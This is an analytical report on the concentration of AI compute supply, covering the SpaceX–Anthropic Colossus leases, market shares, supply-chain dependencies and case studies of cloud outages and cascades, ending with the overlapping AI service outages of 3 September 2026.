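Google, by some estimates the world's largest owner of AI computing, still ran short of capacity in 2026. In June it agreed to rent some from SpaceX for $920 million a month, and described the deal as a short-term bridge to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents. Smaller developers also rent from SpaceX, including Reflection AI, which will pay $150 million a month through 2029, as Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*.

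These lists overlap a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Anthropic and Google both rent from SpaceX, which runs Grok on its own sites. Like the invented benefits office, whose two providers shared one compute site, a real office that paid for Claude and kept Gemini as a backup might have both running in one SpaceX building. It could not check, because SpaceX did not say which data centre Google would use.

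### The Colossus 1 lease

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build Grok, opened Colossus 1 near Memphis in 2024. SpaceX acquired the site when it bought xAI in early 2026, and a few months later it leased the whole of it to a competitor.

There are two explanations for why SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, a newer site, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that SpaceX had planned to train Grok on three campuses working as one, but Colossus 1 was more than ten miles from the other two and its ageing network caused delays. Colossus 1 also held several generations of Nvidia chips, and in a training run the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. The explanations could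 both be true, since these problems would be a reason to move training elsewhere. Neither problem matters much for inference, because each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips and the copies do not have to stay synchronized.

Anthropic was badly short of chips and had been rationing its customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for ten, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On 6 May, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of Colossus 1, gaining more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for its paying plans. The announcement did not include the deal's price or length.

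On 20 May Anthropic said it would also take newer chips at Colossus 2 (HotHardware, *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*). SpaceX was training Grok 5 there, according to a passage from its prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduced, so the two rivals now shared a site. The passage also gives the price. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in each company's later filings.

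| Date (2026) | What Anthropic rents | Price | Earliest exit for either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | All of Colossus 1, over 220,000 chips | Not stated | Not stated |
| 12 June | Capacity at Colossus 1 and 2, about 325,000 chips | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $44 billion to $46 billion | Early November 2026 |
| 26 October | Expanded capacity; number of chips not stated | About $3.1 billion a month from December, up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Early April 2027 for one agreement, end of May 2027 for another |

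Between the June and October filings, Reuters saw a document that put the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). Every version that states an exit right lets either side leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. The October terms moved the end of that period to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, and that SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing became very scarce.

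By December, the SpaceX capacity was due to cost Anthropic $3.1 billion a month. In the whole second quarter, Anthropic had spent $5.6 billion on all its computing, or under $1.9 billion a month. Price is an imperfect measure of dependence, especially for capacity bought in a hurry, but a customer paying that much is not just renting backup capacity.

SpaceX has its own reasons to keep the arrangement going. One customer, identified in its accounts only as "Customer B", supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg has reported that Customer B is Anthropic. If so, Anthropic accounted for about two thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue, which Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, puts at $7.56 billion. However, SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed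 to other customers".

If SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic would lose capacity after three months' warning, but Claude would not switch off. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, finds that Anthropic has arranged another $213.8 billion of capacity that either side may be able to end or that waits on another company's financing, buildings or approvals. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of it by the end of September 2027, months after SpaceX could leave. Amazon's new capacity and the 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, which start to arrive in 2027, would cover some of the gap. If a shortfall remained, Anthropic would probably have to ration again, and these documents don't show which customers it would ration first.

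### How concentrated use is

Contracts show where providers get their computing but not how many organisations depend on each provider. The best recent survey, the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), was led from the University of Cambridge and covers financial firms, AI vendors and 130 regulatory authorities. Among the firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Among the regulators, 48% used OpenAI's models and 24% used no foundation model.

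The firms' figures add up to 183%, so the average firm uses nearly two of these four providers. A firm with two providers may still lack a backup, because a bank, for example, may use one company's model to write software and another's to answer customers, and it can't move either task to the other model without preparation. The survey also counts a firm trying a model in one team the same as one running its call centre on it.

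The cloud layer is more concentrated. Amazon Web Services led, serving 46% of firms and 55% of vendors, and the three largest cloud companies together served more than 80% of the firms. Microsoft's Azure led among regulators that use the cloud, at 39%, though 46% of regulators reported using no cloud infrastructure. Regulators worried more about concentration than the industry did (43% against 28%).

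For the wider economy, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) state in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. They conclude that insurers could face many claims from one defect. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic took 40% of what businesses spent on language models through APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Anthropic comes first by spending but third in the Cambridge survey. Both rankings can be right, because Menlo estimated spending across industries and the survey counted users in finance. Spending is probably the better guide to the damage an outage would cause, though a flawed one, because it rises with the amount of work that would stop.

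Market shares of AI providers and clouds can't be combined to show how much AI work a cloud failure would stop. If Anthropic receives 40% of AI spending and runs partly on Amazon, an Amazon failure could stop anywhere from none to a very large share of AI work, depending on how Anthropic's software had spread the load that day.

### From the data centre to the chip factory

Data centres depend on companies that supply power, chips and memory. Losing some of these supplies could stop inference the same day, while losing others would affect only growth.

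| Link | What happens if it fails completely |
|---|---|
| Provider's or cloud's control plane | Requests can fail within seconds |
| Cooling | Chips overheat or shut down within minutes |
| Power | Batteries last minutes and generators last until the fuel runs out |
| Lease on rented computing | Capacity goes after the notice period, 90 days at Colossus 1 |
| Making of advanced chips | Installed chips keep working; expansion stops |
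| Making of high-bandwidth memory | As for chips |

More data centres are getting their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas-fired capacity dedicated to data centres. A site with its own turbines can keep running through a blackout on the public grid, but it depends on a gas pipeline, and gas is much harder to store on site than diesel.

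Chip production is far more concentrated than any cloud market. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of the fast memory that sits beside them. A war or an earthquake that closed TSMC's factories would be a disaster for the industry, but existing AI services would keep running at first. Computing capacity would then shrink as chips wore out and could not be replaced.

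Even if a halt in chip supply only slowed the growth of computing capacity, it could cause shortages when demand rises as fast as Amodei described. Anthropic's customers would have hit usage limits in spring 2026 even if every one of its chips had been working. During a halt, providers would first fill their spare machines with paying work, leaving less capacity to absorb the next ordinary outage, which would then do more harm.

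### How researchers draw the map

The oldest method of mapping the AI supply chain starts from the models. *Ecosystem Graphs*, published in 2023 by Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, links datasets, models and applications wherever one relies on another, as Microsoft's Bing search engine relied on GPT-4. By March 2023 the graph included 262 such assets from 63 organisations, joined by 356 dependencies. Anyone could use it to trace which products would inherit a flaw in a model, but it left out data centres, so it could not show which products would stop working if one lost power. Cen and colleagues' newer network includes computing companies, but it links firms and does not include individual sites.

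Software makers use a bill of materials, a list of every part in a product, to look up which programs contain a flawed component. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for these lists, have added fields for AI models and training data. The benefits office could use such a list to record which model writes its summaries, which version, and through which gateway. The list would be accurate when written but could go out of date, and it would stop at the provider's API because the office cannot see what lies behind it.

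Registers of suppliers reveal a little more. European data protection law obliges a company that processes personal data for a customer to disclose the other companies it passes the data to, so model providers publish lists of these "sub-processors". In July 2025 OpenAI added Google's cloud to its list for ChatGPT and its API, and named the countries involved. This comes unusually close to stating which product runs where. But such lists give only the company and country, not the site or share of traffic, so a supplier that handles 1% of requests looks the same as one that handles 90%. Some financial regulators require fuller registers from the firms they supervise.

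Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power capacity of large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, partly by counting the cooling equipment outside. The Better Data Center Project started instead from Anthropic's published computing commitments and worked out which power sources would supply them. Satellite images can show that a site has grown and roughly how much power it could use, but not whose requests its chips are processing.

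None of these methods would have connected the benefits office to Memphis. Its bill of materials would list a Claude model, its register would list Anthropic and perhaps a cloud marketplace, and Epoch AI's images would show a large building with chillers beside it. The closest link is Anthropic's announcement that Colossus 1 would improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) interprets this to mean that the site would process those subscribers' requests. On that reading, the office's requests would be processed elsewhere, because it reaches Claude through the API. But if Colossus 1 failed and Anthropic moved its subscribers to other sites, they would compete with the office for the same chips. A map of these dependencies therefore needs to show both where a product normally runs and where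 its traffic goes when something breaks.

This gap also prevents anyone from calculating beta, the share of a provider's downtime that shares a cause with downtime at its backup. Calculating beta for Claude and Gemini would require knowing how much of each runs at SpaceX at the same hour, and whether either company could move that load elsewhere. Neither can be worked out from the contract values in public documents.

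### Why providers keep it private

Some of the reasons for this secrecy are commercial. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its needs and use what they learn to compete with it. Publishing a site-by-site breakdown would give the same information to everyone, including the next supplier it negotiates prices with. Suppliers also have reasons to withhold details. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus but not in later filings, and it did not file the agreements. It argued that they were ordinary business and that the 90-day exit meant it did not substantially depend on them. Investors learned that the commitment was longer than the June terms showed only because Anthropic, the other party, was also preparing to sell shares.

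Security is the other reason. Attackers may target a site, as the drone strikes in the Gulf showed, and thieves or spies may want the models stored on the machines. Cloud companies have long avoided advertising their buildings' addresses for this reason. The case for secrecy is weak at the largest AI sites, whose locations are public and whose cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. It is stronger for keeping private which building serves hospitals, because outsiders don't already know this and an attacker could use it.

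Neither reason rules out a narrower disclosure. A public body choosing a backup needs to know whether its main provider and its backup can end up in the same building or on the same power supply, but it does not need addresses, contract prices or the number of chips. Each company could give a regulator a list of its sites, and the regulator could check the lists for overlap.

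## What major cloud and internet outages show about cascades

Companies keep their supply maps private, so the best evidence of how failures spread between computing services comes from past outages. Some of this evidence is statistical, and most of the rest comes from reports that operators publish afterward.

### Counting cascades in the news

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, and Delft University of Technology used a database of serious infrastructure disruptions reported by news media worldwide. It held about 2,400 incidents when they first analysed it and more than 4,500 by June 2009, according to Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) in *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*.

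When *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) was published, governments tended to see cascades as potentially catastrophic, very hard to predict and increasingly likely. The paper examined press reports and found that most cascades began in just two sectors, energy and telecommunications, as the team's first analysis had also indicated. Fewer sectors set off cascades than many dependency models suggest, and the press hardly ever reported a failure that passed back and forth between two infrastructures. The mutual collapse that coupled-network models predict may therefore be rare in practice.

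Press reports are a skewed sample, though. A citywide blackout makes the news, but a hospital that switches to its generators in time usually does not, so the database probably misses many cascades that somebody stopped early. Reporters also have to work out what caused what, often on the first day, and may miss two-way dependences because they are hard to see from outside. The data also end in 2009, when few public services ran on rented computing.

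*Empirical Framework for Characterizing Infrastructure Failure Interdependencies* (2007) used official reports and press coverage to trace which other systems failed after the power went out in the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America, the 1998 Quebec ice storm and three Florida hurricanes of 2004. Every case involves a major power outage, so the paper can't show how often cascades begin in other systems.

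Operators' post-mortems describe the path of a failure in much more detail. They are biased too, because the company at fault writes them and decides when to publish. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, commits to a public summary only when an incident has broad and significant effects on customers, such as the failure of a large share of control plane requests. The summaries also describe the company's machines in far more detail than the hospitals and offices that depended on them.

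### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs deep inside Windows so that it can catch attackers early. On 19 July 2024, the company sent Falcon a small file of new patterns for spotting attacks. This type of file was defined with 21 fields, but the part of Falcon that read the patterns received only 20 values to compare them with. The mismatch had done no harm for months because every earlier file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. The new file required a real comparison, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) adds that the company's checking tool had passed the file because it was also written to expect 21 values.

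More than 8 million Windows machines, by the count in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, received the same faulty file directly from CrowdStrike, so the crash did not spread from one computer to another. The company released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), those choices did not apply to pattern files, so customers who stayed behind could still receive the faulty one.

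The failure then spread from each crashed computer to whatever depended on it. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that people in Phoenix and Portland could still call 911, but dispatchers had to handle the calls without their computer system. In Middletown, Ohio, 911 calls did not arrive, and the police published other numbers to call. In Columbus, firefighters could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles. The outage also reached driver-licensing offices and election databases in several states, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*. In Britain, family doctors had to rebook appointments, as the minister Ellie Reeves (2024) said in *2024 Statement on CrowdStrike*.

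The best measurements cover American hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) were already scanning the public internet addresses of hospitals that used one widespread brand of patient-records software, to detect ransomware attacks. Their paper, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, counts a hospital as disrupted if far fewer of its addresses responded than usual, or if its records system stopped responding to outside requests. On 19 July, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) were disrupted. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans. The method can't show whether hospital staff found workarounds or whether any patients were harmed.

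CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that crashed every time they started couldn't download a repair, so somebody had to go to each one. Of the hospital outages that the address scans detected, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows customers' machines were back online after ten days.

### Amazon in Virginia, October 2025

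Amazon's failure began in the system that directs other software to DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's own services use to keep track of their work. Software looks up the database's address in DNS, the internet's directory, and Amazon updates its address records there automatically. One program writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program, each in a different zone, carry out the plans.

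On the night of 19 October 2025, one of these copies ran unusually slowly. While it was still working through an old plan, another copy installed a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with the old one, and the other copy deleted that old plan, which was now live. This left the database's address in the Virginia region blank, and the automation could not repair it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what happened next.

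| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address disappears, and software can no longer connect to the database |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the address, but customers still can't start new virtual machines |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and restart parts of the system that manages the servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | New machines start again, but many have no working network connection |
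| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off an automatic failover that is removing healthy machines |
| 10:36 a.m. | The backlog of network settings clears |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main services have recovered |

Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. The failure was in the control plane, which manages Amazon's physical servers through leases that it must renew every few minutes. Renewal depended on the database, so leases expired during the night, and a server without a lease could not accept new virtual machines. When the database came back, the control plane tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before finding one that worked.

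The recovery then caused more failures. Amazon had a backlog of network settings to send out, so new machines started before they could communicate. The load balancers' health checks on these machines alternated between failing and passing. The extra checking slowed the health-check system, and this triggered an automatic failover that took capacity out of service. Some customers then had too few machines for their traffic.

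Amazon does not name the customers who lost service, but it reports that callers to organisations using Amazon Connect, its call-centre product, got busy tones, error messages or silence for much of the morning. A public helpline built on Connect in Virginia would have failed too. The messaging service Signal stopped for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). Amazon's own support desk was also unreachable for almost three hours. It had moved to another region as designed, and its software could handle getting no answer from the accounts system, but the accounts system returned wrong answers that locked out legitimate customers.

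The missing address accounted for 2 hours 37 minutes of the 14-and-a-half-hour disruption. A few customers' data warehouses stayed down until the next morning. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a wider failure that the same database set off in the same region a decade earlier.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, its engineers changed the access permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate entries. Cloudflare's systems used that query to build a file that helps tell human visitors from bots. The duplicates pushed the file past 200 entries, the most that the software routing traffic could handle, and the software crashed (Cloudflare, 2025).

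Cloudflare generated the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. The permission change was reaching the database gradually, so some versions of the file were good and some were bad, and the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's engineers thought this looked like an attack, especially because the company's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, happened to go down at the same time. They spent more than an hour and a half on a storage service whose problems were only a symptom, and installed a good file at 14:30, about three hours after errors began.

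Other Cloudflare products failed because they relied on the same routing software. Staff at customer organisations could not log in to workplace applications through Cloudflare's access service, though people already logged in could carry on. Most customers could not sign in to the dashboard that controls their Cloudflare settings, because its login page used another Cloudflare product that was down. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed the dashboard for another 50 minutes. The last services recovered at 17:06.

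Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which did not crash. Instead, the same bad file that caused the crash made this version give every visitor a score of zero, which marked them as bots. Any site that blocked bots would have turned away real people while Cloudflare's system appeared to work, which is an example of silent degradation.

Cloudflare names no public bodies among the affected customers. But the outage caused by its oversized file disrupted two competing AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service owned by Cisco.

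### The Gulf, March 2026

At about 12:30 UTC on 1 March 2026, objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators, as 404 Media reported from Amazon's status page. Drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in the country, and another landed near a third, in Bahrain. Amazon described structural damage, lost power, and water damage from putting out the fires (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

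At first, most Amazon services were able to move traffic away from the burning zone and were recovering within hours, according to an update that IsDown (2026) copied. After a second Emirati zone was damaged, only one of the region's three zones was working normally, and some services in that zone suffered because they depended on the other two, according to Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*. In Bahrain the initial damage affected a single zone, but when the software company Kong tried to move its service to the others, it found that critical Amazon services were not responding anywhere in the region. Kong got a read-only version of its control plane running the next day, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

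The longest public record comes from MongoDB, which runs databases for other companies on Amazon's machines. On 2 March MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) reported Amazon's estimate that recovery would take at least a day, and listed waiting as one of three options for customers. Conditions in Bahrain worsened later that month, and w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) cites a Reuters report of a second disruption there. By 26 March MongoDB's customers could no longer modify their databases in Bahrain. By 1 April they could not run, move or restore them from backups there, so customers who had waited for the repair could no longer move out.

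In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in the burnt Emirati zone or only in Bahrain. By then, most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or data that had stayed accessible (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon's update on the Emirates, reproduced by StatusGator, listed all three zones there as affected.

The services that stopped included banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. That article adds that the US military, which runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon, did not disclose whether the strikes had affected it. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) shows that from 3 March, Amazon sent updates about Bahrain privately to affected customers. Outsiders have therefore had to follow the case mainly through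 companies like MongoDB.

### How the four cases differ

| Case | Time to fix the original fault | Time to recover | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | About 10 days to reach 99% of machines | Common cause, then a cascade from each crashed computer |
| Amazon, Virginia | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14.5 hours | Cascade between Amazon's services, with overload during recovery |
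| Cloudflare | 3 hours | 5.6 hours | Common cause for websites, overload at login, silent degradation for some |
| Amazon, Gulf | Not repairable in places | More than six months | Common cause, then a cascade into undamaged zones |

In all three software cases, engineers fixed the original fault within about three hours. Restarting everything that had stopped took longer, and companies seem to rehearse this step least. Amazon, for example, had tested its server-management system at large scale but has only now begun building tests of how that system recovers.

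In the operators' post-mortems, overload appeared only during recovery and only inside the company that had failed. None of the operators describes displaced customers overloading a competitor. However, the competitor's engineers would be the ones to see that, so it is unlikely to appear in the failed company's post-mortem.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare made the same mistake 16 months apart. Each sent a file to all its machines within minutes, treating it as data that needed less caution than new program code. They moved quickly because attackers change their methods quickly and security software has to keep up. After its outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages and let customers control when to accept them. Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks user input and to add more switches for turning features off across its network, but its first list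 of fixes did not include staged release.

Amazon's fixes were also a mix of specific and general. It turned off the faulty DNS automation worldwide pending a repair. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, and a control that slows incoming work when a queue grows too long. That control would help against overload whatever the cause. In the Gulf case, Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had spanned several zones and exceeded what its services are designed to withstand (InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026)).

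### Do several zones or regions protect a customer?

Zones protect against the loss of one building. They worked on the first day in the Emirates but failed there and in Bahrain once the damage spread. They offered no protection in Virginia, because the database had one address for the whole region. The program that updated that address ran as three copies in separate zones, so that it could survive the loss of one. The fault came from two copies interfering with each other, which could not have happened with a single copy.

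Using a second region gave much better protection. During the Virginia outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though the copies lagged behind. In the Gulf, MongoDB told customers with databases spread over several regions to expect little or no impact. But some dependencies between regions were hidden. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, could not run queries in any region because the software looked up user groups in Virginia. Using several regions also did not protect against the bad files from CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which were sent everywhere.

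Relying on a second region also requires keeping a current copy of the data there and, as the Emirati insurer's case showed, having permission to use it.

### Would a second cloud have helped?

InfoQ (2025) reported that after the Virginia outage, engineers argued about whether to spread their workloads across regions or leave the public cloud. The post-mortems offer only indirect evidence, since none compares customers who used one cloud with customers who used two.

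Either a second cloud or a second Amazon region should have kept a service running through the Virginia failure, provided that a usable copy was already running there. A second region is usually simpler because the software needs less adaptation. A second cloud also protects against faults that reach all of one company's regions, such as the Redshift problem, but that problem was small compared with the rest of the outage.

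In the Gulf, a second cloud would have helped if its buildings were out of range, and that distance mattered more than who owned them. A second cloud would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers if it also ran Windows with Falcon, or Cloudflare's customers if visitors reached both clouds through Cloudflare. The benefits office could pay for both OpenAI and Anthropic, check that they run in different data centres, and still lose both for an afternoon if they depend on the same software or network provider.

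Switching in a hurry creates new risks. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had improvised workarounds, including who approved emergency routing changes and whether staff had moved work to personal devices. An office that sends claimants' files to an unapproved chatbot during an outage may restore its service but cause a data breach.

### Does physical damage behave like a software fault?

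For the first day or so, an outage caused by physical damage can look the same as one caused by software. Customers in the Gulf saw rising error rates, and Amazon's early updates described a localized "power issue". Software dependencies also disrupted undamaged zones, much as they had in Virginia.

After that, recovery from a software fault differs from recovery from physical damage. Engineers can undo a software change, and the data are usually still there, but they can't undo a fire. In the Gulf, Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, and then the region was hit again. An operator's early estimate of recovery time is also less reliable after physical damage, because it depends on the cause having ended. The Gulf estimate went from "at least a day" to several months, and some data were never recovered.

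CrowdStrike's outage falls between the two. The fault was in software, and the company corrected it in little more than an hour, but someone had to repair each affected machine in person. For a public body, the useful distinction is whether the supplier can restore service remotely.

### What carries over to AI inference

The lesson about control planes also applies to AI inference. During the October 2025 outage, a model provider with copies of its model already running in Virginia could have kept answering requests, as long as it did not need DynamoDB to check customers' keys. But it could not have reliably added copies as American offices opened, because new machines kept failing until after 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's routing mistake in December 2025 was also a control plane failure, but inside a model provider.

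Slow restarts should be worse for inference, because each machine has to load a very large model before it can serve requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider must restart 1,000 copies of a one-terabyte model from storage that can deliver ten terabytes a minute. If all the copies load at once, they all finish after 100 minutes. If the software gives up on any copy that takes more than 30 minutes, none ever finishes, which is roughly how Amazon's leases failed. Loading 100 copies at a time would bring the first 100 back into service after ten minutes. Providers can shorten loading times by keeping models on local disks, but only if the disks survive and hold the right version.

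An outage leaves a backlog when the work still has to be done afterward. People mostly abandon a chat that fails, but a benefits office still has to summarize its case files. If its AI service can process 25% more files than arrive in a normal hour, the backlog from a six-hour outage takes 24 working hours to clear (six divided by 0.25). Every other office that waited will be using its spare capacity at the same time. Early in the Gulf incident, Amazon advised customers to keep retrying failed requests, which is reasonable for one customer but risky if thousands do it at once.

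Automatic health checks are another common weakness. Amazon's health checks removed working machines because the checks had become unreliable. An inference service that treats slow answers as a sign of a broken machine could also remove working machines during a rush, when they are slow because they are busy. Each removal would leave more work for the remaining machines.

Some of the harm in these cases is less likely with inference. A provider can store copies of a model's files in many places, so a fire like the one that destroyed customers' data in the Emirates need not destroy the model, although the office's own records may be in the affected region. The office also would not have to repair hundreds of computers by hand, because the model runs on the provider's machines.

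The largest difference is that lost AI capacity is harder to replace. Most of Amazon's Gulf customers could restart elsewhere because ordinary servers are plentiful and much alike. AI chips are scarcer and more varied, and a model set up for one kind may need considerable work to run on another. Justin Copie, the head of an Amazon partner company, told Haranas, when discussing the strikes, that people don't realize "how scarce" inference capacity is. If a fire destroyed Colossus 1, Anthropic would still have Claude, but it would have to find other chips for all the work done there.

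## Outages of AI services, including those of 3 September 2026

SpaceX's computing centre in Memphis, where Anthropic rents capacity, had an outage on 3 September 2026, and Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all failed that morning. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* during the outage. These outages are the best public test so far of whether failures spread between AI companies, but the evidence is incomplete because each company explained only its own part.

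### What happened on 3 September

Times are in UTC. The first errors, at 13:23, came at 9:23 a.m. in New York.

| Time | Service | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13:23 | Claude | Errors begin on several models |
| 13:30 | Grok | Outage begins on the web, in the apps, on X and in the API |
| 13:41 | Claude | Anthropic announces that it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | ChatGPT | A routing error starts to lock out some users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex |
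| 14:58 | ChatGPT | OpenAI first posts about the problem |
| 15:17 | ChatGPT | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 15:25 | Claude | Only two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still have raised error rates |
| 16:16 | Claude | Errors end |
| 16:55 | ChatGPT | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 17:07 | Grok | Service returns |

According to published records, Grok was down for 3 hours 37 minutes and Claude for 2 hours 53 minutes, while OpenAI's routing error lasted 34 minutes. Most of the Claude times come from Anthropic's status updates, as copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the start and end times of the routing error.

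The total length of ChatGPT's disruption is the least certain of the three. Xinhua describes another period of errors after the routing error, which OpenAI also resolved. But Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status updates, lists a single incident from 14:58 to 16:55, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that OpenAI closed the case at 16:15. ChatGPT may therefore have been disrupted for anything from 34 minutes to more than two hours. Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026) gives 93 minutes as the time all three services were disrupted at once. That figure covers the time from the start of ChatGPT's routing error to the end of Claude's errors, so it assumes that ChatGPT never fully recovered in between. If only the routing error counts, the overlap was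 34 minutes.

The start times also conflict. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure but lists Claude's start as seven minutes earlier. That gap is too small to show which service failed first, because companies often post about a problem after it has begun. OpenAI took 15 minutes to post on 3 September, and Anthropic took 16 minutes during a Claude outage on 24 August, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

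None of the three services stopped completely for everyone. Anthropic listed its most capable models as failing, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but not Sonnet 5, a smaller model. Sonnet 5 had only a separate 22-minute incident that day, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). A benefits office that used Sonnet 5 for its summaries might have lost less than half an hour of work, while one that used Opus 5 lost most of the morning.

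Grok's failure was broader, stopping both the "US East" and "US West" versions of its API, which suggests that both relied on Memphis. A customer who used one region as a backup for the other would have lost both.

The outages also cascaded to at least one company that resells AI models. Cursor, a programming tool, lost its Grok models, automations and cloud agents, and attributed this to the failures at Claude and Grok, according to an automated scan of status pages and news by Keenable (2026). Cursor sells access to models from several providers, but some of its own features evidently depended on particular ones.

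### Why did three services fail together?

#### A shared site

SpaceXAI gave the most specific explanation. It confirmed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). It did not name the partners in the apology, but Anthropic was renting all of one SpaceX site near Memphis and part of another. Anthropic attributed Claude's failure to an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier. When WIRED asked, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attributed its problems to an outside source.

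A more detailed account appeared about a week later in 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that draws on The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*. According to 杨, construction work had affected a power line, and SpaceX said the outage had knock-on effects for Anthropic and Google. If so, the Memphis outage contributed to Claude's failure. This is probably right, since the two services failed within minutes of each other and Anthropic depended heavily on SpaceX, but it rests on a second-hand report, and Anthropic's own explanation was too vague to confirm it.

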